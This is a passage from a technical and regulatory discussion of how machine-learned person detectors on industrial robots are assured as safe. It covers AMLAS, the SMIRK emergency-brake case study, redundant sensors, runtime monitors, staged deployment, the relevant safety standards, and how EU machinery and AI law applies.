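1. Scoping: The developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. They can ask less of it if a component without machine learning provides redundancy.
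2. Requirements: They translate these into properties that a test can measure, for example that the detector identifies people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose.
3. Data: They specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They then collect separate sets for development, for their own tests and for verification.
4. Learning: They train candidate models, select one, and record their decisions in a log.
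5. Verification: Engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not had access to. They can also use mathematical proofs, but a proof that tiny changes to the pixels don't affect the result says little about rain.
6. Deployment: The developers install the model in the system, predict which errors it will still make, and test whether the system copes with them. During use, the system monitors assumptions such as a minimum light level.

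One of the guidance's examples for the last stage is to keep treating a pedestrian as present when the detector misses them for a few frames, because people don't suddenly disappear. This helps only after the detector has found the pedestrian.

AMLAS sets out what developers should argue but not how much evidence is enough. The argument also rests on an explicit assumption that the requirements from the first stage are correct, which the assurance case for the whole system has to justify. If a team requires 93% where 99.999% is needed, it can complete its AMLAS case and still have a dangerous robot.

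### SMIRK, a published assurance case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake for cars, and publishes the full safety case with the software and data. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its operating conditions are a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves at less than 15 km/h.

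A simulated radar looks for objects on a collision course. If one is less than four seconds away, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

The checks are meant to prevent ghost braking, when the car brakes for something that isn't a person. Borg and colleagues reasoned that the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract ghost braking. For most robot arms, avoiding missed people matters more than avoiding unnecessary stops, since an unnecessary stop injures nobody and there is no driver to react when the system misses someone.

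The data came from eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, each moving through 616 scripted scenarios. Five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, stood in for other objects. The team put different figures in the development, internal test and verification sets, which prevented leakage between them. However, the 208,884 verification pictures contain only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from one company tested the detector that another company had trained. The table shows the results on the verification data.

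| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first two rates are shares of all pictures, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. The position error never exceeded 12.8 centimetres, and the limit was 50. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements.

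The reported numbers also support a less favourable reading. The written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, not the 3% in the results. The complete system fails on 2.3% of sequences, so it does not meet the requirement as written.

The anomaly detector is the main cause. Within 50 metres it increased the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, perhaps because none of the three figures in the development data wore work clothes. All the figures moved through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the pictures. On that assumption, the system missed the construction worker in about 9% of pictures within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most difficult group, and the system passed that check. Once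 SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object, so later pictures can't correct the mistake.

The researchers then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK gave the brake signal at the first possible moment in every one, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two, which could not be predicted from the detector's score. In one of these, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11.0 to 3.1 m/s before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. Hard braking would normally slow a car much more in the second or so before they met, so there may be a problem with the brakes or their simulation.

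SMIRK also braked in 25 randomly varied copies of these scenarios. Even if all 50 runs were independent, the system could fail to brake in up to 6% of similar encounters. The 93% requirement doesn't establish that such a failure rate is acceptable, because Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for SMIRK, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of injuries.

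They are open about much of what their evidence leaves out:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody scripts it, so the detector met few objects that it could mistake for a person.
- Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, so the tests can't show whether a real radar would pick up everyone.
- The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, and they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. An industrial arm works almost entirely within that range.
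- The terms caused confusion. If a box covers too little of a real pedestrian, it counts as a false positive, although braking would be right.
- Similar scenarios can give considerably different results in another simulator.

The companies involved were also reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study. It also makes it harder for an assessor to check whether the people who did the work were independent.

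### A second channel without machine learning

SMIRK brakes only if both its radar and its camera detect something, so neither sensor can make up for a miss by the other. If each missed 1% of people independently, the car would fail to brake for 1.99% of them. A robot that stops when either sensor detects a person would fail to stop for only 0.01%, but it would also stop for false alarms from either sensor.

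The second channel doesn't have to use machine learning. It can be a laser scanner or motion detection, which compares successive pictures and reports any area that changes. Both would also react to carts. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for cars, where a laser alone can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles and stopping for everything is too conservative.

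In the production hall, a scanner could stop the arm for anything within the protective separation distance, while the learned detector would slow it for people farther away. Carts outside that distance could then pass without stopping the arm. If the detector missed a person, the arm would keep its speed until the scanner stopped it, so the scanner's zone has to be large enough for a stop from full speed.

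The benefit is large if the channels fail independently. With the detector's bound of 0.3%, the second channel can miss at most one person in 180,000 if the two are to stay below one joint failure in 60 million encounters. Showing this takes 540,000 clean encounters instead of 180 million. (The confidence in the combined result is somewhat lower than 95%, because either bound could be wrong.)

Now suppose that in a share q of encounters, a pallet load hides the worker from both sensors. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates in all other encounters, the probability that both sensors miss the worker is

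q + (1 − q) × p₁ × p₂

If q is one in 1,000, both sensors would miss the worker in about 0.1% of encounters, which is 60,000 times the target. At 60 encounters an hour, that would happen about every 17 hours. Better software wouldn't prevent these misses, because no light from the worker reaches either sensor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The next table shows what each channel would probably do in four situations. The entries follow from how the sensors work, not from measurements.

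| Situation | Learned camera detector | Motion detection, same camera | Laser scanner near the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a protective suit | May miss | Detects while the worker moves | Detects |
| Headlights shine into the camera | May miss | May miss | Detects |
| Worker lies still | May miss | Misses | Detects if the beam is low enough |
| Pallet load between worker and robot | Misses | Misses | Detects only the load |

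Collapsed workers are among those a learned detector is most likely to miss, and motion detection adds little for them. When a pallet load hides a worker, a sensor in another position helps more than another kind of sensor in the same place. NVIDIA offers robot makers a design that adds cameras around the worksite to the robot's own sensors, and one of these might show the hidden worker. But if the same detector processes all the images, it may miss a worker in a protective suit from every angle. According to the company, its robot computer also has over 22,000 hardware safety mechanisms, but these catch faults in the chip and don't help when a working chip runs a detector that misses somebody.

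### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the detector while the robot works and triggers a stop or another response if it suspects an error. Unlike drift detection, it can react to a single picture. Ferreira and colleagues group monitors mainly by what they examine:

- the input, for example whether the picture is unlike the training data
- values inside the network
- the output, for example whether a person flickers in and out between frames
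- data from another sensor, such as a lidar or a second camera

A check for flicker can't reveal a person the detector never draws a box around. A monitor that uses another sensor can detect that person, unless that sensor misses them too.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of the detector's errors that it lets through. If the detector misses 1% of people and the monitor lets through 20% of those misses, 0.2% of people are still missed. Developers have to measure this miss rate on pictures where the detector fails. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this because a detector can be right about unfamiliar pictures and wrong about familiar ones. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, rejected thousands of pictures in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found a pedestrian.

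False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. One common score is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. At ten frames a second, rejecting 5% of good frames means a false alarm every two seconds on average. A robot that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false stops, but it would also delay necessary ones.

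Published scores may also be unreliable. In an earlier study, Ferreira and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they tested several monitors that had done well in the original papers.

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fixed robot arm can usually just stop, although it may still trap somebody already in its grip. This is an advantage over cars, because emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway and a driver may take over too late.

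### Staged deployment and near misses

Developers can collect evidence in the workplace before the robot depends on the detector. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in its real environment while a stable system is in use. A laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything approaches, while the learned detector only records its decisions. At 60 encounters an hour and 16 hours a day, three months would provide about 86,400 encounters. If the detector missed nobody, the developer could claim a miss rate below one in 28,800.

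The plant could then let the detector control the arm at low speed, and raise the speed later. Each step needs its own records, because people may behave differently once the arm no longer stops for every cart.

A shadow deployment can't reveal people whom both systems miss. Statisticians estimate such hidden cases with capture-recapture, a method that originally served to count animals. Borg and colleagues used it to estimate how much work remained after several reviewers had independently inspected a document. Suppose both sensors report 9,860 people, only the scanner reports another 90, and only the detector reports another 40. If their misses are independent, the estimated number of people missed by both is

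90 × 40 / 9,860 ≈ 0.4

But if a pallet load had also hidden ten workers from both sensors, the records would contain the same numbers. The method assumes that the sensors miss people independently, which is what the developer wants to check. An outside reference, such as a door that counts everyone who enters, could reveal the ten workers that both sensors missed.

Injuries are too rare to tell managers much about a single site, so near misses are more useful. A plant can define a near miss as any stop in which the worker came closer than planned, and record the distance, place and cause. If nine of 12 near misses happen at the same rack, managers know where to put a mirror or another sensor. At the American bottling plant where a driverless forklift killed a worker, a record of each time plastic blocked a sensor could have served as a warning.

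To estimate an injury rate from near misses, the plant would have to know what share of them would have led to an injury under slightly different circumstances. It also needs to count encounters, because 12 near misses in 1,000 encounters are far worse than 12 in a million. The robot's log will leave out the worst cases, in which no sensor detected the worker and the arm never stopped.

### How much the learned detector should carry

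Some engineers would accept a learned detector based on statistical tests if its use is narrow enough. For example, one technician might enter a locked robot cell once a day, in the same overalls and through the same door. To meet PL b, the system may fail in at most 0.024% of these encounters, which the developer can show by staging 12,500 of them without a failure. At one a minute, this takes 26 eight-hour days. If the tests include the controller and the brakes, with a dummy in place of the technician where necessary, they measure the outcome that matters, so no one has to judge whether the developers reviewed their data carefully enough.

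Others hold that a learned component should never perform a safety function alone. Its misses recur whenever the same situation does, and nobody can list all those situations in advance. Even in SMIRK's nearly empty world, a learned check rejected a construction worker far more often than the other figures. A laser scanner, by contrast, has a specification that a tester can check with a simple object. It may take up floor space and cause some unnecessary stops, but a plant can measure those effects, unlike the risk from a weakness it doesn't know about. However, workers may bypass a scanner that keeps stopping the arm for carts. A scanner also can't replace the detector if the robot has to stop for people and keep moving for objects at the same distance.

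The third view is that a structured argument can combine partial evidence. Engineers already accept such arguments for systematic failures in ordinary machines, for which ISO 13849-1 has no formula. Staged tests can cover people on the floor, a second sensor can cover protective suits, and a physical barrier can keep people out of blind spots. An explicit argument also lets outsiders find mistakes, and SMIRK's published numbers let them find the one about the construction worker. However, SMIRK's argument had already passed peer review with the conclusion that the system met every requirement.

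These views differ partly over whether failures are independent, which a developer can test. If the detector misses 30% of staged people on the floor, about 1,000 encounters will produce 300 misses. If the second channel catches all 300, it misses fewer than 1% of the people the detector misses, at 95% confidence. With a detector miss rate of 0.3%, the joint miss rate would be below 0.003%. This calculation doesn't assume independence, but the result holds only if the 300 misses have the same mix of causes as misses in the workplace. If the developer staged no pallet loads, for example, the test provides no evidence about them.

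It is harder to show by testing that a use is narrow. In the locked cell, suppose that one entry in 5,000 is by a visitor in ordinary clothes, which the tests did not cover. If the detector missed every visitor, those misses alone would amount to 0.02% of entries, close to the limit of 0.024%. A year of door records contains only 365 entries, so even if none was by a visitor, the true share could be as high as 0.8%. The plant therefore can't rely on observation and has to control who enters, for example with a door that cuts the robot's power unless a trained technician unlocks it. But if the door always cuts the power when it opens, the cell no longer needs a detector for people who enter that way.

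The remaining disagreement is about how much a review, a datasheet or a well-built argument should raise confidence in a system's safety. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in assurance cases, such as a shared cause of failure or a group with a high miss rate, and giving the cases to assessors who don't know where the flaws are. If most assessors found most of the flaws, their approval would be some evidence that a case is sound. A developer would have little reason to rely on either of two teams' verdicts if they reached opposite ones on the same case.

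## What standards and European law accept as evidence

Two testers examining the same light curtain will nearly always get the same result, because a standard specifies what they must place in its beams. No comparable test exists for a machine-learned person detector, but European law still requires the manufacturer to show that the machine is safe. From January 2027, some manufacturers will also need an outside body to confirm this.

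### Testing a light curtain with a rod

IEC 61496 is the international series of standards for protective equipment that detects people without touching them. It relies on type tests, in which a laboratory examines specimens of a design and the result applies to every copy built the same way. For a light curtain, the test piece is an opaque rod as thick as the smallest object the curtain must detect, for example 14 millimetres for a curtain that protects fingers. The tester moves the rod through the protected field, and the curtain must respond to it at every position.

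This result also holds for objects the tester never tried, because of how the beams are spaced. Suppose each beam is 4 millimetres wide and a new beam starts every 10 millimetres. A 14-millimetre rod then covers at least one beam completely wherever it crosses the field. Any other opaque object at least that thick, such as a finger, a sleeve or an arm in a fire-protection suit, does the same, so the laboratory doesn't need to test a representative sample of arms.

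A laser scanner detects objects by the light they reflect, so dark surfaces are harder for it to detect than pale ones. IEC 61496-3, which covers scanners, therefore includes a test with a black piece that reflects only about 1.8% of the light. If the scanner detects this piece at the edge of its zone, it will also detect grey overalls there, because they reflect more light. A brighter surface can still cause problems, for example when a reflective strip overloads the receiver, and the standard has separate tests for highly reflective surfaces and for interfering light. Engineers can devise these tests because they understand what happens to the light between the laser and the receiver.

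Nobody can rank people in this way for a learned detector. Reflective clothing makes a worker easier for a human driver to see, yet two of the three cars in the IIHS tests did not slow down for it. A detector that finds someone in black overalls in a dark aisle may still miss someone in orange overalls in a bright one. DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of the German Social Accident Insurance, notes that classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. Such systems are deterministic at their core, but tiny changes in the surrounding conditions can change what they do. A set of labelled pictures therefore supports only a statistical conclusion, and only about encounters like those in the pictures.

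Passing the rod test doesn't show that the installer mounted the curtain far enough from the arm, and a scanner that passes with the black test piece still misses a person lying below its beam. But an installer can find both problems by measuring the curtain's distance from the arm and the beam's height above the floor.

The series also has technical specifications for cameras. One covers cameras that monitor a reference pattern and respond when something hides part of it, and another covers stereo cameras, which measure distance from two viewpoints. Both detect that something is in the way, so a tester can again use physical test pieces. Neither specification includes a test for whether software can tell a worker from a cart.

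### Sensors and robots without a suitable type test

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification, guides makers of sensors that no product standard covers and makers of systems that combine several sensors. The maker analyses which properties of people and their surroundings affect detection, states the limits of use, and shows that the sensor works within those limits. The sensor can also output a confidence level for a measurement, so that the robot can slow down when confidence drops.

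This approach suits a learned detector better than a rod does, but it depends on the maker knowing which properties matter. Most of these are known from physics for a radar, such as the target's size, material and movement, but the developer of a neural network has to find them by testing and may not think of an amber beacon. A low confidence value helps only if the detector's confidence drops when it is wrong.

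ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in part 1 and the installation around it in part 2. It states functional safety requirements more explicitly than the previous edition did. Because the separation distance is now mandatory, an integrator has to measure how long the sensor takes to respond and how long the arm takes to stop. But the standard has no procedure for working out how often a learned detector misses someone.

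### Guidance on AI in safety functions

According to IBF Solutions, which sells software and training for machine safety, ISO/TR 22100-5 was an initial attempt in 2021 to bring machine learning into machinery safety. The draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment, includes the report's contents. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Functional safety and AI systems*, is broader and assigns each use of AI a usage level based on how much it influences a safety function. The table applies these levels to the arm in the production hall.

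| Use of the learned model | Usage level |
|---|---|
| It decides when the arm stops | A1 |
| It only diagnoses faults inside the safety system | A2 |
| It helps engineers develop the safety software | B1 or B2 |
| It slows the arm for people farther away, and a laser scanner stops it | C |
| It counts people for production statistics and can't affect the arm | D |

The scanner arrangement belongs to level C because the detector is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. Whenever the detector misses something, the scanner has to stop the arm.

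TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II is for AI that those standards don't fully cover, but for which engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to achieve them. Class III is for AI for which engineers can't identify such properties and methods. A deep network that detects people might reach class II if assessors accept the developer's methods as sufficient. Whether they are sufficient would be the main dispute at level A1 but hardly matters at level D.

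TR 5469 lists several problems with testing, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift. It recommends relating the distribution of the data to the hazard analysis, so that dangerous situations are well represented even if they are uncommon. It is a technical report with no requirements, so nobody can certify a detector as complying with it.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is more detailed about data but covers only road vehicles. It treats a dataset like a safety-related part with its own life cycle. Developers analyse what could go wrong with the data, write requirements, collect and label the data, verify and validate the dataset, and maintain it afterwards. They must consider properties including completeness, representativeness and the independence of training data from test data. A robot developer can use the same procedure to derive data requirements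 from the robot's task, much as Gauerhof and colleagues derived theirs from a pedestrian crossing. The standard sets no general minimum number of images, because the number needed depends on the claim being made.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements, with guidance and examples. As of October 2026, it is still in development. A manufacturer can use the drafts for planning, but there is no published edition against which to claim compliance.

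### The Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a manufacturer has to show that a machine meets the law's essential health and safety requirements before selling it. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can use harmonised standards to help show compliance. These are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, and a product that complies with them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

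The procedure depends on the product. For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and signs a declaration. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two entries in Part A concern machine learning:

- Point 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety component, by the regulation's definition, is one that a company puts on the market independently.
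- Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind, and only those systems need the outside assessment.

Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". A manufacturer can assess these itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed this in the draft minutes of its April meeting. At that time, the Commission had not yet published its first decision listing harmonised standards under the new regulation.

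The regulation sets no maximum miss rate. Its Annex III requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and that protective devices keep people from reaching moving parts. No learned detector could meet these requirements if they were read literally, and neither could much other equipment. The annex therefore provides that if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to fully meet an objective, it must get as close as possible. Manufacturers, standards and notified bodies determine how close is close enough for a person detector.

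The technical file must contain test results. If sensor data control safety-related operations, it must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the "data, development, testing and validation processes used". A good datasheet would supply much of this description. But the regulation doesn't specify how many encounters a test needs or who must be in them, so a manufacturer's description could be accurate and complete even if the evidence was weak, such as 300 encounters with three colleagues.

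In a type examination, a notified body studies this file and a specimen of the product. If the manufacturer hasn't used harmonised standards, the body runs the tests it considers appropriate or has someone else run them. Its certificate is valid for at most five years, and the manufacturer must report any change that may affect compliance. Retraining a detector will usually be such a change.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, Annex III also requires a record of the safety software's decisions, kept for one year. Its stated purpose is to demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. A record of detections and stops doesn't show what the system failed to detect, so a manufacturer that wants to investigate those failures must also keep the sensor data.

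### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most learned detectors don't change after installation, because their developers freeze the parameters after training and copy the model onto each robot. It is disputed whether such a model has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broad reading that it calls capability-based. Under this reading, the criterion is whether the system can adapt its behaviour, and a model with fixed parameters may qualify if training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* makes the same point about pre-trained models. The company has a commercial interest in this reading, because more manufacturers would then go to testing companies.

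The narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, because a frozen model doesn't evolve. DGUV's testing organisation makes the same technical distinction, though it doesn't settle the legal question. It separates systems that stop learning before use, and then always behave the same way, from systems that keep learning during operation. It advises that systems that keep learning must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions.

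The text of the regulation has some support for both readings. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life cycle, which suggests changes after sale. But it also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. A person detector that kept adjusting itself at work could hardly comply, so the narrow reading would leave few products in points 5 and 6, and it would be odd to create two categories for them. The regulation also says that a category may be put in Part A because methods for assessing the risks of new technologies are uncertain, and they are just as uncertain for a frozen network.

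The practical effect depends on how the detector reaches the market. The table follows from the wording of the regulation.

| | If a frozen model counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately as a protective device | Notified body (Part A, point 5) | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements (Part B) |
| Detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | Notified body for the detector system (Part A, point 6) | The robot maker's own assessment, if nothing else in Annex I applies |

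The dispute makes little difference for now to a detector sold separately, because no harmonised standards under the regulation address AI yet. For a built-in detector, the outcome determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the evidence. Under the narrow reading, a robot maker could install the same network that a sensor company had to submit to a notified body, and approve it without outside review. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a worker beside the robot faces the same risk in both cases. That is a reason to adopt the broad reading or change the wording, but it doesn't prove that legislators intended the broad reading.

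Notified bodies will probably shape the answer first. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, lists sheet 00.513 on points 5 and 6. The regulation requires notified bodies to use their coordination group's documents as general guidance. The Commission is also preparing a guide to the regulation, which IBF Solutions expects in the fourth quarter of 2026. Neither the sheet nor the guide can bind a court, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning definitively.

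### How machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in certain products. Machinery was originally one of these products, so a camera system that stops a robot when it detects people could have come under two sets of technical requirements.

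On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to products in Section B. Those products remain subject mainly to the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, some provisions on testing, and the closing articles.

In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and can extend this period by another two. The acts must reflect the relevant AI Act requirements on high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious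 incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

Harmonised standards for the new requirements will take time. Until they exist, a manufacturer may use standards written for the AI Act, and a system that complies with them is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on AI. This option is of limited use so far because the AI Act standards are also late. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate request for standards on AI in machinery is planned.

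The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, this article applies only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product needs third-party assessment under its own sector's law. The dispute over frozen models therefore also affects the new data requirements, which may not apply to a built-in detector if the robot maker is allowed to assess it without a third party. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe draft Commission guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May, but these create no new obligations and predate the July change.

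Regulation 2026/1744 also narrows the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude AI meant only to improve performance, convenience or efficiency. In the production hall, a manufacturer could argue that the scanner provides the safety and the detector only keeps the arm from slowing down for carts. But a component also counts if its failure endangers somebody, so the argument works only if the scanner's zone is large enough for the arm to stop in time from full speed.

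### What Article 10 requires of datasets

Article 10 of the AI Act is the closest European law comes to a requirement on benchmarks. As adopted in 2024, it requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The datasets must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting in which the system will work.

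The provider must also record where the data came from and how annotators prepared them, state what they are supposed to represent, assess whether there are enough of them, look for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps. The dataset from the car plant, though well documented, would not be enough for the cold store. Article 10 allows several datasets to meet the criteria together, so the manufacturer could add recordings from the store.

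The article does not specify a quantity. The cold store's 12 kneeling workers may be "sufficiently representative" if kneeling is rare there, but they are too few to support a low miss rate. A single number would hardly suit a law that also covers medical devices and recruitment software, but the delegated acts for machinery could require manufacturers to derive the number of encounters from the miss rate they claim. Article 15, which the delegated acts must also reflect, requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This declaration would be much more informative if it gave a miss rate per encounter, with its upper bound, instead of an average precision.

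The argument for moving these rules into the Machinery Regulation is mainly that it would avoid duplication. According to the recitals, the two laws might overlap, and the special nature of machinery justifies a sector-specific approach. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. A single assessment could also be better for safety, because someone who examines the detector together with the brakes is more likely to notice a delay that neither separate test included.

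Trade unions object that this kind of simplification weakens the protection of workers, and there are grounds for concern in the legal text. The Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months before the AI requirements must. The delegated acts need only reflect the "relevant" requirements, and nobody yet knows which ones the Commission will consider relevant. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's own duties won't apply instead. EUROGIP notes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not to remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

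Article 26 of the AI Act, as adopted, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. Whatever the Commission chooses, this duty no longer applies to machinery, and Article 26 isn't among the articles that the delegated acts must reflect. Employers must still consult workers about new technology under older European law on workplace safety.

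The delay is a weaker objection to the sectoral approach itself, because machinery would probably have faced just as long a delay if it had stayed in Section A. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to August 2028 for the products that stayed there.

### What certificates cover in 2026

Some certification companies are preparing to assess learned systems statistically. In 2026, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD made an agreement on statistical test evidence with QuantPi, a German company that makes software for testing AI models. Such tests could give assessors a repeatable way to estimate a detector's miss rate for each posture or to check whether a darker picture changes the result. However, the agreement does not certify any detector, and software can only analyse recorded encounters.

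The certified products that come closest to a person detector measure distance or movement. SICK, a German sensor maker, advertises a three-dimensional camera, safeVisionary2, as certified to PL c. The camera calculates distances from the time its light takes to return. Veo Robotics, an American company, claimed PL d for FreeMove, which used several cameras of this type to work out which parts of a robot cell were occupied. Inxpect, an Italian company, claims PL d for radar sensors that detect movement in a zone. According to the companies' descriptions, the certified function is to detect that something is there, and none of the three products needs a learned model of what a person looks like.

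We know of no public certificate for a learned person detector that stops an industrial robot on its own, though one may exist. Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body may release the contents of its evaluation report only with the manufacturer's agreement, so outsiders often can't see what it tested. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, so for some years buyers will see certificates issued under both the directive and the regulation.

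An accurate certificate for a whole robot can still be misleading, because it may cover the emergency stop, the speed limit and a laser scanner at PL d but not the camera that recognises people. A certificate for an "AI camera" may cover the electronics but not the software's failures to detect people. The buyer has to look for the exact safety function in the certificate or its annex. If that function is "stop when an object enters the zone", a cart will also trigger it, and the certificate provides no evidence that the system can tell a cart from a worker.
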